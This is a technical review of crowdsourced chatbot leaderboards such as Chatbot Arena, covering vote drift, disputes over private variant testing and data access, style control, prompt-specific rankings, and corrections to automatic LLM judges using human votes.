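The study identifies voters by network address, which several people may share, and it lacks the text of the prompts. A model released in 2023 wasn't trained on the events of 2024, so its answers to questions about recent events would get worse over time. This could explain part of the rise, but the seven difficulty labels don't record how recent a subject is.

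Chen and colleagues also found that subtracting the monthly change measured on pairs without a given model removed most of that model's trend. Across 18 models, this reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The cause therefore seems to be common to all the models. It could be rising standards, but it could also be outdated knowledge, since every unchanged model's knowledge gets older.

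#### Does a common shift cancel within a battle?

If users must choose one answer, judging both more harshly by the same amount doesn't change their choice, because only the difference in strength matters. The votes from 2024 support this. When users chose one of the two answers, they chose the stronger model's 66.5% of the time, with no trend. Over 7.4 months, any change in that figure was at most 1.9 points in either direction, at 95% confidence, although users became about 14 points more likely to reject both answers. The evidence from 2023 is weaker, because the stronger model's share fell in the first few months, when there were few votes.

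The shift doesn't cancel completely if the platform counts "both are bad" as half a win for each model, as Chen and colleagues did in their own ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins two-thirds of decisive votes, and the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, roughly the change in 2024. Its average result falls from 61.7% to 59.3%, and its rating lead from 83 points to 66, even though users who pick a winner still choose it two-thirds of the time.

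This narrows the gap between two models without reversing their order. But when models are shown unequally, it can give identical models different scores. If identical models A and B were each compared with the weaker model, A only at the start of 2024 and B only at the end, B would appear 17 points weaker.

Votes from direct chats have the opposite effect. Arena doesn't count a battle in a direct chat if the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts there is for one of the two answers. A model with many of these votes will tend to have larger leads over weaker models than one whose votes include more ties.

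A shift in taste that favours some models wouldn't cancel out. If users grew tired of flattery, for example, models that flatter them would lose votes to models that don't. Chen and colleagues measured an average over many pairs, which could hide such changes in individual pairs.

### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is best known for claiming that Arena's rules favoured a few large companies. Singh and colleagues combined data on about 2 million battles and 243 public models. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena published a reply disputing many of their claims and accepting some of their recommendations.

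The researchers looked for models that companies were testing under code names by running a script that collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They traced 27 private models on the main board to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the vision board, for a total of 43 shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers found no private models from academic labs. These counts rely on the models' answers, and 14 private models remained unidentified.

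Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that only some companies knew about. Arena replied that it had published its rules for unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. But it promised to state explicitly in future that developers could test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules hadn't made this clear. Arena didn't dispute the count for Meta, but said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

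#### How much does choosing the best variant add?

A developer who tests several variants and publishes only the best score benefits partly from luck. According to Singh and colleagues, if N variants are tested, the best score will be above the average by roughly

σ √(2 ln N), where σ² = σ_true² + σ_noise².

Here σ_true is the spread of the variants' true scores and σ_noise is the typical error in each measured score, about 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. For 50 identical variants, σ_true is zero and the formula gives 17.7 points. This approximation is a little high, as the exact average for the best of 50 is about 14 points. Arena's own simulation gave 11, so the two sides nearly agree on how many points luck adds to the best score.

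The two sides disagreed about variants that really differ. Singh and colleagues simulated 20 such variants and found that the best score was about 50 points above the average. An earlier version of the graph had shown a gain of about 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objected that the gain depended on how different the researchers had assumed the variants were. It also argued that one purpose of a benchmark is to find better variants.

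Suppose a developer tests 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. Under the formula's assumptions, the best measured score will be about 47 points above the average. About 43 of those points will reflect real differences between the variants, and only 4 will be luck. Arena is therefore right that most of the gain in such a case reflects a model that its users prefer.

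The comparison between companies can still be unfair. A developer who submits 50 variants can see which does best on Arena, while one who submits a single variant has to guess which to choose. The leaderboard doesn't show how many variants each developer tried. The variant that does best with Arena's users and prompts also may not be the best for other customers.

Arena pointed out that the part of a score due to luck shrinks as new votes arrive. If the test votes stay in the fit, 3,000 votes after release would halve the luck from a 3,000-vote test. More votes would reduce it further, but they wouldn't reduce the advantage of having found a better variant.

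#### The test with identical models

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to Arena without revealing that they were the same. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly ±21 points each, overlapped. Arena was right that this is ordinary noise, since the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 times the standard error of the difference.

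But with errors of this size, a developer who submits two copies of a model and publishes only the higher score gains about 6 points on average. Overlapping intervals don't remove that bias, and neither do the rank spreads that Arena now publishes.

The researchers also submitted two release candidates of the larger Aya Vision 32B. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it was probably real.

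Luck can help a developer even without private testing. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied developers who release several copies of a model publicly and care about the rank of their best one. They proved that even if every vote follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, an extra copy can raise a developer's chance of first place because it gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. The extra copy also changes the competition for every other model, but that effect is small when each pair has many votes.

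Hays and colleagues propose asking developers to rank their own models. If the votes put two of a developer's models in the opposite order, both get the lower of the two scores. Suppose two copies of a model score 1,507 and 1,495 by luck. The developer can't know beforehand which copy will score higher, so half the time it ranks the luckier copy first and keeps the 1,507, and half the time both copies get 1,495. Its top score averages 1,501, the same as for a single copy. They proved that, under this rule, no other way of submitting models can gain a developer much once each pair has enough votes.

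#### The version of Llama 4 on the leaderboard

Meta's Llama 4 release raised the separate question of whether the model on the leaderboard was the one people could use. In a statement quoted in April 2025 (Willison, 2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customised for human preference. Arena added the publicly available version to the site and said it would update its rules. A developer who releases a model early on Arena must now confirm in writing that it is identical to the one planned for public release, and Arena removes the model if the two differ.

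### Unequal exposure and access to data

Singh and colleagues measured how often each model appeared in the battles they collected. Models from Google and OpenAI reached a maximum daily rate of 34%, those from xAI 22%, and those from Meta 17.9%, while models from the startup Reka reached 3.3%. They concluded that large companies received up to ten times as much exposure as some others.

These figures exaggerate the lasting difference. Each is a company's highest rate on any single day, and companies with more models had more chances of a high rate. The figures also come from small samples. OpenAI's 34% was 34 battles out of 100 on 28 February 2025, when GPT-4.5 was new, and Reka's 3.3% was five battles out of 151. Some models from large companies also appeared rarely, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which was never in more than 1.7% of a day's sampled battles.

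Arena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience, and that the biggest labs often had several of the best models. This explains the unequal sampling but doesn't show that the scores stayed comparable. Once Arena reweights the pairs, extra battles don't by themselves bias a model's score, but they can when prompts or voters are changing, because a model shown more often at launch gets many of its votes from that period.

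Private testing also reduces other models' exposure. Singh and colleagues noted that Arena gives new models, including private ones, extra battles, which leaves fewer for older public models.

#### Who receives the prompts?

A company that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles, or use what Arena had published. Developers whose models appeared more often therefore got more information about what Arena's users ask for. When Cohere went from one variant to three on the site, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

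Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all data and Google 19.2%. Eighty-three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 8.9% went to 41 models that the researchers classed as fully open-source because of their more permissive licences.

Arena objected that the paper's figure of only 8.8% for open-source models left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena's own figure for all open models was 40.9%. In the revised paper, open-source and open-weight models add up to 38.6%, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about which models to call open-source. Neither figure changes the estimate that two companies received about 40% of the data.

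#### Does Arena data help a model score higher?

Prompts from one month can help a developer prepare for the next because some of them recur. Singh and colleagues looked at 197,217 single-turn prompts sent to Cohere's models and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Including close matches raised this to 9%.

They then trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, GPT-4o chose between each version's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested each version's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

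| Share of training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. Arena replied that this result is not evidence about its own leaderboard, because ArenaHard has a fixed list of prompts and no human votes. Singh and colleagues had argued that ArenaHard was a good substitute because its rankings correlated 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation comes from comparing many different models, so it doesn't show that a training change that raises one model's ArenaHard result would raise its Arena score by a similar amount.

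The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model answer Arena-like prompts in ways GPT-4o prefers, but it doesn't show how many Arena points the data adds. It also doesn't show that the model merely learned the test, because MMLU measures knowledge through multiple-choice questions, and a model could get better at open-ended conversation everywhere without improving on MMLU. In its first response, which The Decoder reported, Arena's team said that helping models meet millions of people's preferences was good. That is true if Arena's users want the same things as the model's other users.

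### Retired models

Arena stops showing older models to make room for new ones, and sometimes because a developer withdraws access. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, but Arena's code officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement, official or not, affected 80% of proprietary models, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models.

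Weighting votes by time can't correct these models' scores, because the models have no battles on recent prompts. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulation of four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Early battles were mostly on the first task and later ones mostly on the second. In one version all four models took part throughout, and in the other D left halfway.

On the second task, D beat B 80% of the time and C 90% of the time, but lost to A 80% of the time. When D left, its ranking did not reflect these improved results. A had one fewer easy opponent, and B and C had one fewer difficult one. A and D therefore ranked lower than they would have if D had stayed, while B and C ranked higher.

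The researchers chose these win rates to make the effect easy to see. D's chance of beating B rises from 10% to 80% between the tasks, a much larger change than most shifts in Arena's prompts would cause. The simulation shows that retiring one model can change the order of the others, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens on Arena.

In a further simulation of 2,000 battles among seven models, the ranking matched the models' true strengths when every pair met, but four models were out of order when each faced only a few of the others. More votes would fix the order if the Bradley-Terry model holds and a chain of opponents still connects all the models. If no chain connects two groups, their scores can't be compared. Singh and colleagues warned that retiring models from Arena could eventually cause this, but didn't show that it had happened.

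### What has changed since 2025?

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's newest policy.

| Recommendation | Newest policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives an unreleased model's results privately to its developer, who may withdraw the model during the test |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Developers may test several variants, "subject to our system's constraints", with no number given |
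| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | No such rule |
| Choose pairs by the sampling rule in the 2024 Chatbot Arena paper | Public models usually have equal chances, with unspecified adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list of models retired from battle mode |

Arena has also changed how it labels scores from private tests. In its 2025 reply, it promised to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the newest policy, a similar label, "preliminary", applies to any model that Arena tested anonymously before its release. Arena removes the label once the model has "enough fresh votes", but doesn't specify how many. It has no similar requirement for older public models, whose scores may rest mainly on votes from several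 years ago.

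## Can control over the examples be recovered after the votes are in?

An evaluator can recover some control after the votes are in, though not over which prompts users sent. The evaluator can change how much each vote counts, adjust for differences between the answers, or predict votes from a prompt's wording. The evaluator can also save the prompts and have an automatic judge compare every model on them. These methods rely on assumptions that the votes alone can't confirm, and some change what the score measures.

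### Reweighting votes to a chosen mix of prompts

Suppose a software company wants to choose between models A and B, and 80% of its prompts are about code. The arena has 1,000 votes on this pair, but only 100 of them are on coding prompts.

| | Coding | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the arena's votes, p | 10% | 90% |
| Share of the company's prompts, q | 80% | 20% |
| Weight of each vote, q/p | 8 | 0.22 |
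| Model A's win rate, θ | 30% | 55% |

Model A wins 52.5% of the 1,000 votes. On the company's mix, its win rate is

Σ_c q_c θ_c = 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 55% = 35%,

where c runs over the types of prompt. The company should choose B, although A leads in the arena. For a ranking of many models, the same weights can go into the Bradley-Terry fit alongside the weights for pairs.

Reweighting costs precision, because a coding vote now counts 36 times as much as any other vote. The usual measure of this loss is the effective number of votes,

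n_eff = n / Σ_c (q_c² / p_c).

Here it is 1,000 / (0.8²/0.1 + 0.2²/0.9), or 155. The further the company's mix is from the arena's, the fewer votes remain:

| Coding share in the chosen mix | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|
| 10% (the arena's own mix) | 1,000 |
| 30% | 692 |
| 50% | 360 |
| 80% | 155 |
| 100% | 100 |

The last row is a category leaderboard, which keeps the coding votes and discards the rest. Narrow categories fill slowly. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated that a stable ranking for SQL, a database query language, would need 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts were about SQL, so the site would have to collect 500,000 to 830,000 votes in all. Text Arena now takes six to ten weeks to collect that many.

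The company also has to assume that the arena's coding votes are a fair guide to its own coding work. If arena users mostly want short scripts while the company's programmers edit a large private codebase, the weights correct coding's share of the total, but the coding votes still mostly reflect performance on short scripts.

Arena's own categories can't be used directly in this arithmetic because they overlap. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) notes that prompts in Arena's public release of 140,000 votes often belong to several categories at once. An evaluator would first have to sort the prompts into groups that don't overlap, such as "coding and mathematics" and "coding only". Seven yes-or-no categories can produce 128 groups, many of them nearly empty.

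Language may affect rankings more than the type of task does. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* divided about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models into groups and fitted a separate ranking to each. Rankings for a single language or language family matched their group's votes much better than the overall ranking did, while rankings for a single task hardly improved on it. But some groups had as few as 50 votes, and a ranking that estimates 52 model strengths can closely match 50 votes even if they are random. Rankings fitted to random groups of votes separated the models less than the language rankings did, so the effect of language is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

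### Adjusting for how the answers are written

An evaluator can also adjust for differences between the two answers in a battle. Voters tend to prefer long answers with plenty of formatting. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group where Chatbot Arena began, published a ranking that controls for length and formatting in a post titled *Does style matter?*

As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the method adds four terms to the Bradley-Terry formula:

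log-odds that the left answer wins = ξ_left − ξ_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The z values measure how much the answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists, and the γ values measure how those differences affect the vote. For length, z is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so it is 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens but 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens.

Suppose model A always writes 600 tokens where model B writes 400, so z is 0.2. Suppose also that γ for length is 1 and that A wins 60% of the votes, a lead of 70 Arena points. Length accounts for 0.2 of the log-odds, or 35 points. A's style-controlled lead is therefore about 36 points after rounding, so A would win 55% of the time if the two answers were equally long.

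Style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models in the 2024 ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Of the style features, length had by far the largest effect. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026), which describes a smaller arena that uses the same adjustment. With style control, the usual conversion from a score gap to a chance of winning holds only when the two answers don't differ in style.

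The regression estimates γ from battles in which the length difference varies. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. But the answer may be long because it contains a useful explanation, such as the working for a maths problem. The regression would then subtract some of the effect of substance along with that of style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledged this problem and said they hoped to run randomised trials.

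LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for the number of emojis and for five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. These controls have the same weakness, and LMArena warned that a positive tone might go along with better answers. The technique can also adjust for other features of a battle, and *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models on data analysis, uses it to correct for users who favour one side of the screen.

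Correcting for the side of the screen is uncontroversial, because the platform assigns the side and it is unrelated to the model. Correcting for style is more debatable, because style is part of the model's output. A reader who wants to use a chatbot as it comes should care about the unadjusted score, since they will have to read any long-winded answers. A developer who plans to specify the length and format of every answer may learn more from the adjusted score. An evaluator can't settle which score to publish by collecting more votes.

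### Predicting a leaderboard for each prompt

A category leaderboard can use only the votes in its category. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, or P2L, learns from all the votes at once. Frick and colleagues took small language models and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that gives a strength for every chatbot. For a prompt z,

P(i beats j on z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i(z) − θ_j(z))).

Prompt-to-Leaderboard (P2L) trains models to predict votes. Because prompts rarely recur, it relies on their wording. A new question about SQL resembles earlier ones, so votes on those affect P2L's predictions for the new question.

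An evaluator can then choose any mix of prompts, Q, and average the predicted win rates over it:

P(i beats j under Q) = Σ_z Q(z) P(i beats j on z).

A final Bradley-Terry fit turns these win rates into one ranking. Suppose A's strength is 2 units above B's on coding prompts and 1 unit below on poems. A should then win 88.1% of the time on code and 26.9% on poems. On an even mix it should win 57.5% of the time, which gives it a lead of 52 Arena points. Averaging the strengths instead would give 87 points and overstate how often A wins.

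Frick and colleagues trained P2L on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes covering 130 chatbots, with versions from 135 million to 7 billion parameters. They tested it in several ways:

- **New votes.** On 41,507 votes held back from training, P2L predicted the winner better than the ordinary leaderboard did. Its improvement over the leaderboard was several times the leaderboard's improvement over a coin toss. That is a low bar, since a single ranking predicts individual votes only slightly better than chance.
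- **Categories.** For Chinese and mathematics prompts, averaging P2L's predictions over 100 to 250 prompts came close to the ranking from thousands of real votes. Both are large categories, so this doesn't show that P2L works for rare ones.
- **Choosing a chatbot.** In January 2025, four versions of P2L joined Chatbot Arena as competitors. Each sent every prompt to the chatbot that it rated highest for that prompt. The best version scored 1,389, against 1,364 for Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest chatbot available to it.
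- **Questions from elsewhere.** On LiveBench, a set of 1,000 questions with objective answers, the largest version also did better than any single chatbot it could choose.

The January test is the most convincing. Part of the 25-point lead may be luck, because it is the best result from four versions and a larger version scored lower. But all four beat Gemini-exp-1206, which was possible only because different chatbots were better on different prompts and P2L often identified the better one.

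P2L can change the mix of prompts but not the mix of voters, so a ranking for medical questions still reflects what Arena's visitors like in medical answers. It also gives a single estimate of each model's strength, without showing whether that estimate is based on thousands of similar prompts or none.

Work from 2026 addresses the missing uncertainty. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, replace the language model with a simpler formula,

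θ_i(x) = β_0i + x · β_i,

where x lists measurable features of the prompt. This lets them calculate a range of possible ranks for each model on each kind of prompt. In one example, they used prompt length as the only feature and ranked five models from a set of about 55,000 Arena votes. The estimated order changed with length, but the ranges also widened. For long prompts, the votes couldn't put several of the models in any order.

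Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026) also calculate uncertainty for separate tasks. According to Sargent and colleagues, Li et al. assume a few underlying patterns explain how models' strengths vary between tasks, so votes on one task help rank models on another.

### Turning users' prompts into a fixed benchmark

An evaluator who saves the prompts can give each one to every model. This restores the full score matrix and the adaptive methods that depend on it. But the users who wrote the prompts have left, so someone or something else has to judge the answers.

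Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, automated the whole process in a system called BenchBuilder. They used it to make Arena-Hard, the set of 500 prompts that Singh and colleagues later used to test the effect of training on Arena data:

1. Start with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, and remove duplicates, longer conversations and prompts in languages other than English.
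2. Group the rest into about 4,000 topics.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as being specific, complex or in need of expert knowledge.
4. Drop prompts with fewer than six of the qualities and topics that average fewer than five.
5. Draw two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

GPT-4 Turbo evaluates a model by comparing the model's answer to each prompt with one from an older GPT-4. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order the second time in case it favours one position. The 1,000 judgments cost about $20 per model.

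#### How well does it agree with the arena?

Li and colleagues compared the result with Chatbot Arena's English ranking of 20 models in April 2024. Their measure gives a pair of models 1 point if both rankings separate them with confidence in the same order, −1 if they do so in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking doesn't separate them with confidence. Averaged over pairs, Arena-Hard scored 90.9% and MT-bench scored 26.6%.

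The correlation between the two orders was 93.2%. The 98.6% that Singh and colleagues cited comes from a narrower comparison that used only hard prompts and applied style control to both rankings. The 20 models also ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 70B, so the test doesn't show that an automatic judge can order today's leaders, which are only a few points apart.

Li and colleagues also applied BenchBuilder to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The 250 prompts it selected reached 88.6% agreement with Chatbot Arena, compared with 36.4% for 250 chosen at random.

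This selection also changes what the test measures. BenchBuilder favours difficult, technical requests and doesn't reweight the results to match the mix of requests users actually make, so a model that is excellent at casual conversation gets little credit for it. Li and colleagues acknowledge the technical slant and the lack of longer conversations and languages other than English.

#### What automatic judges get wrong

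The ranking depends on the judge. Replacing GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus lowered agreement from 90.9% to 66.7%. GPT-4 Turbo also ranked OpenAI's models slightly higher than people did and Anthropic's lower. Combining its verdicts with Gemini 1.5 Pro's reduced this bias and raised agreement to 91.5%.

Judges can also reward style. When Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to give more detail, its score rose from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed version scored 39.8 and the ordinary one 41.7, so the advantage disappeared. Telling the model to use more formatting barely changed its score without style control (44.9), but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 34.9. Li and colleagues concluded that models can't game the style-controlled score through length or formatting. Their results support this, but also suggest that style control can penalise a model for formatting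 that hadn't helped it.

Comparing two answers side by side can make such biases worse. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested judges on pairs in which one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the correct answer 36% of the time when it compared the two directly and 52% when it scored them separately. For GPT-4o, the figures were 86% and 88%. On ordinary MT-bench answers, direct comparison worked better. GPT-4o matched human judgments 69% of the time when it compared answers directly and 52% when it scored them separately.

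Agreement with people is also a limited goal. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that automatic judges' preferences didn't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

Newer judges still often disagree with individual voters. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of the human preferences in a set of 55,000 Arena votes. The disagreements come partly from the judge's errors and partly from differences among people, and one vote per comparison isn't enough to tell the two apart.

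### Correcting automatic judges with human votes

A judge can be wrong about many individual votes and still be useful if some human votes are available to correct its average. Statisticians call this correction prediction-powered inference, and PULSE uses the same idea to correct its predicted scores.

Suppose people have voted between models A and B on 1,000 prompts, and a judge has compared the models' answers to those prompts and to 10,000 others.

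| | 1,000 prompts with votes | 10,000 prompts without votes |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 54% | unknown |
| Judge prefers A | 61% | 60% |

The judge favours A by 7 percentage points more than people do. Subtracting this from its 60% on the other prompts gives 53%. In general, the estimate is

human average + λ × (judge's average without votes − judge's average with votes),

and the example uses λ = 1. If both sets of prompts come from the same mix, the two judge averages are equal apart from chance. Their difference is then zero on average, so even a badly biased judge doesn't bias the result. What the difference adds is information about whether the 1,000 prompts happened to favour A.

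The weight λ matters because a poor judge adds noise. If the judge agrees with 68% of the votes, as GPT-5.2 did, setting λ to 1 gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 from the human votes alone. The best λ, about 0.33, gives an estimate of 53.7% and a standard error of 1.5. At that weight, the 11,000 automatic judgments reduce the standard error only as much as about 130 extra human votes would.

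A better judge would help more, but it could only predict how preferences vary from prompt to prompt, not how users will differ over the same answers. In the earlier example, where Model B won 50% of votes on advice and 90% on code, a judge that predicted both rates exactly would reduce the number of votes needed by at most 19%.

Sargent and colleagues report larger gains. Adding an AI judge reduced the mean squared error of the scores by 30–36%, depending on how the platform chose pairs. But they simulated the votes by picking the answer that another AI model scored higher and counting near-equal scores as ties. Unlike real people, these simulated voters never disagreed about the same two answers, so the gain with real votes would probably be smaller.

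The correction must also be reweighted for unequal sampling, as ordinary votes must. When leading models got extra battles, the standard method's 90% intervals contained the true difference 17% of the time for the worst pair, compared with 88% after reweighting. Using the judge alone gave 0%, because its intervals were centred on the judge's preferences instead of people's.

#### A new model with no human votes

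A developer may want to know where a new model would rank before anyone has voted on it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, propose a method called ANCHOR for this case. It describes each judge by

log-odds that the judge prefers i to j = c(θ_i − θ_j) + h.

Here θ is a model's strength among human voters, c is the judge's sensitivity to differences in that strength, and h is the judge's bias towards certain features of the answers. ANCHOR estimates c and h from older models that both people and judges have compared. It then estimates the new model's θ from the judges' verdicts on that model.

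The researchers tested ANCHOR on 20 Chatbot Arena models with 23,284 human votes, treating each model in turn as new. Its predicted ranks were off by 0.55 places on average, compared with 0.85 for the next-best method. Its intervals were meant to cover the true score 95% of the time, but they contained the score from human votes for only 14 of the 20 models. Errors in the human scores may explain some of the misses.

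ANCHOR assumes that each judge treats the new model's answers as it treated similar answers from older models. If the new model writes in a way that no earlier one did, the older votes don't show how to correct the judge. Adding more automatic verdicts also helps only up to a point, because how well ANCHOR can translate a judge's preferences into a human score still depends on the human votes on older models.

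### Gaps that only new votes can fill

If a kind of prompt never appears in the arena, there are no votes to reweight, but the gap may be too small to change which model is better. Suppose model A beats model B on 53% of a company's prompts, excluding those about legal contracts, which never appear in the arena. If contracts make up 5% of the company's prompts, A's overall win rate must be between 50.4% and 55.4%, so A is the better choice however it handles contracts. If they make up 20%, the range is 42.4% to 62.4%, and the company needs new evidence to choose.

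P2L would still estimate the models' strengths for a contract, and an automatic judge would still pick a winner, but the company couldn't check either result without human votes on contracts.

Missing voters cause the same problem. If lawyers never visit the site, reweighting the votes can't recover their preferences. Even if some do visit, their votes can't be identified unless the platform records occupation.

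The platform may also never have shown two particular models together. Bradley-Terry's indirect estimate for that pair can be wrong, as it is for related models. A judge could compare the two directly, but its bias on that pair may differ from its bias on the pairs people voted on, and the only way to find out is to show the pair to people.

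## How could a platform choose the pair after seeing the prompt?

The platform can read a user's prompt before deciding which two models will answer it. It could send coding prompts to one pair and requests for poems to another. This would restore some of the control that an evaluator loses in an arena, and would help most in finding the best model for each kind of prompt. For a ranking by average performance, it would usually reduce the number of votes needed by only a few percent, unless some pairs are very unevenly matched on some kinds of prompt.

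### The formal problem

Each battle has three steps:

1. A user sends a prompt x, which arrives with probability q(x).
2. The platform draws a pair of models, a, with probability π(a|x). This probability can depend on the prompt and on all earlier votes.
3. The user prefers the first model in the pair with probability θ(a, x).

The share of battles that combine pair a with prompt x is q(x)π(a|x), or q(x)π(a) if the platform ignores the prompt when choosing the pair. With a fixed benchmark, the evaluator can set every share freely. A platform that chooses the pair after seeing the prompt falls in between, because it can divide the coding prompts among pairs however it likes but can't get more coding prompts than users send.

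The best choice of π depends on what the platform wants to learn:

- **The best model on average.** This is the model with the highest win rate against the others over all the prompts that users send. Zhou and colleagues left this problem open for arenas.
- **A full ranking.** The platform has to put every model in order of average performance, including close neighbours in the middle of the board.
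- **The best model for each kind of prompt.** The result is a rule that names one model for code, perhaps another for poems, and so on. Sending each prompt to the model that should answer it best is called routing.

### An example with two kinds of prompt

Suppose half of all prompts are about code and half ask for help with writing. The platform is comparing A with B and C with D.

| Chance that the first model wins | Coding | Writing |
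|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 50% |
| C against D | 50% | 80% |

Suppose users send 100 coding prompts and 100 writing prompts. If the platform draws pairs at random, A and B get about 50 of each, and A is expected to win 40 of the coding battles and 25 of the writing battles. That total of 65 wins in 100 is 3 standard errors above an even split. If the platform instead sends every coding prompt to A and B and every writing prompt to C and D, A is expected to win 80 of 100, which is 6 standard errors above an even split. With random pairs, the platform would need four times as many votes to get equally strong evidence that A and B differ.

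Part of this advantage comes from separating the two kinds of prompt, which the platform can also do after collecting the votes. With random pairs, A's 40 wins in 50 coding battles are 4.2 standard errors above an even split. Compared with analyzing those coding votes separately, sending all the coding prompts to A and B reduces the number of votes needed only by half.

Matching pairs to prompts this way also leaves some comparisons unmade. With no votes comparing A and B on writing, the platform can't rule out that B writes much better and should have the higher average. It also doesn't learn whether C or D is better at code.

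If the platform wants to estimate each pair's average win rate, it should favour the opposite matches. Votes vary more when a pair is even (standard deviation 0.5) than when it splits 80 to 20 (0.4), so five coding prompts should go to C and D for every four that go to A and B. But this lowers the variance of each average by only 1.2% compared with an equal split. If the 80% win rates were 98%, the reduction would be 24%.

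### What limits the choice

Some kinds of prompt are too rare to spread across many pairs of models. Frick and colleagues found that 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts were about SQL. At 12,500 votes a day, about 75 would be on SQL prompts. One hundred models form 4,950 pairs, so with random pairing each pair would get an SQL vote about once every 66 days.

If the platform sent all the SQL prompts to the ten pairs among five leading models, each pair would get 7.5 votes a day. By Lee's formula, separating two models 50 points apart takes 510 direct votes, or 68 days at that rate. During those 68 days, the platform would collect no SQL votes on the other 95 models, because each prompt can go to only one pair.

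Each prompt still gets only one vote, even if the platform reads it before choosing the pair. The platform could later send a similar prompt to the same pair, but that prompt would come from a different user.

Choosing the pair after seeing the prompt has drawbacks for users. The platform has to classify the prompt before sending it to the models, which adds a delay, and Chi and colleagues found that programmers vote less often when they wait longer. The most informative pair may also be two models that are bad at the user's task, and a user who gets two poor answers may not return.

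The choice of pair would also affect developers, because a rule that picks certain models more often for coding prompts would give those models' developers more coding data.

### Why each vote needs a new weight

If the platform chooses pairs by prompt, each pair gets its own mix of prompts. Suppose 1,000 coding prompts and 1,000 writing prompts arrive, and the platform sends A and B 90% of the coding prompts and 10% of the writing prompts.

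| | Coding | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on A and B | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Expected wins for A | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Weight of each vote, 1/π(a\|x) | 1.11 | 10 | |
| Weighted votes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Weighted wins for A | 800 | 500 | 1,300 |

A wins 77% of the recorded votes, a lead of 210 Arena points. Its true average win rate is 65%, a lead of 108 points. As with prompts that change over time, weights based only on how often each pair appears can't correct this overestimate. Dividing each vote by the probability of drawing its pair for that prompt gives 1,300 out of 2,000, or 65%.

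As with the weights for pairs, the probability cancels out of the average:

Σ_x q(x) π(a|x) × θ(a, x)/π(a|x) = Σ_x q(x) θ(a, x) = θ(a),

which is the pair's win rate over everything users typed. The bias resembles the one that arises when users pick the models, but here the platform sets the probabilities itself and only has to record them before each battle.

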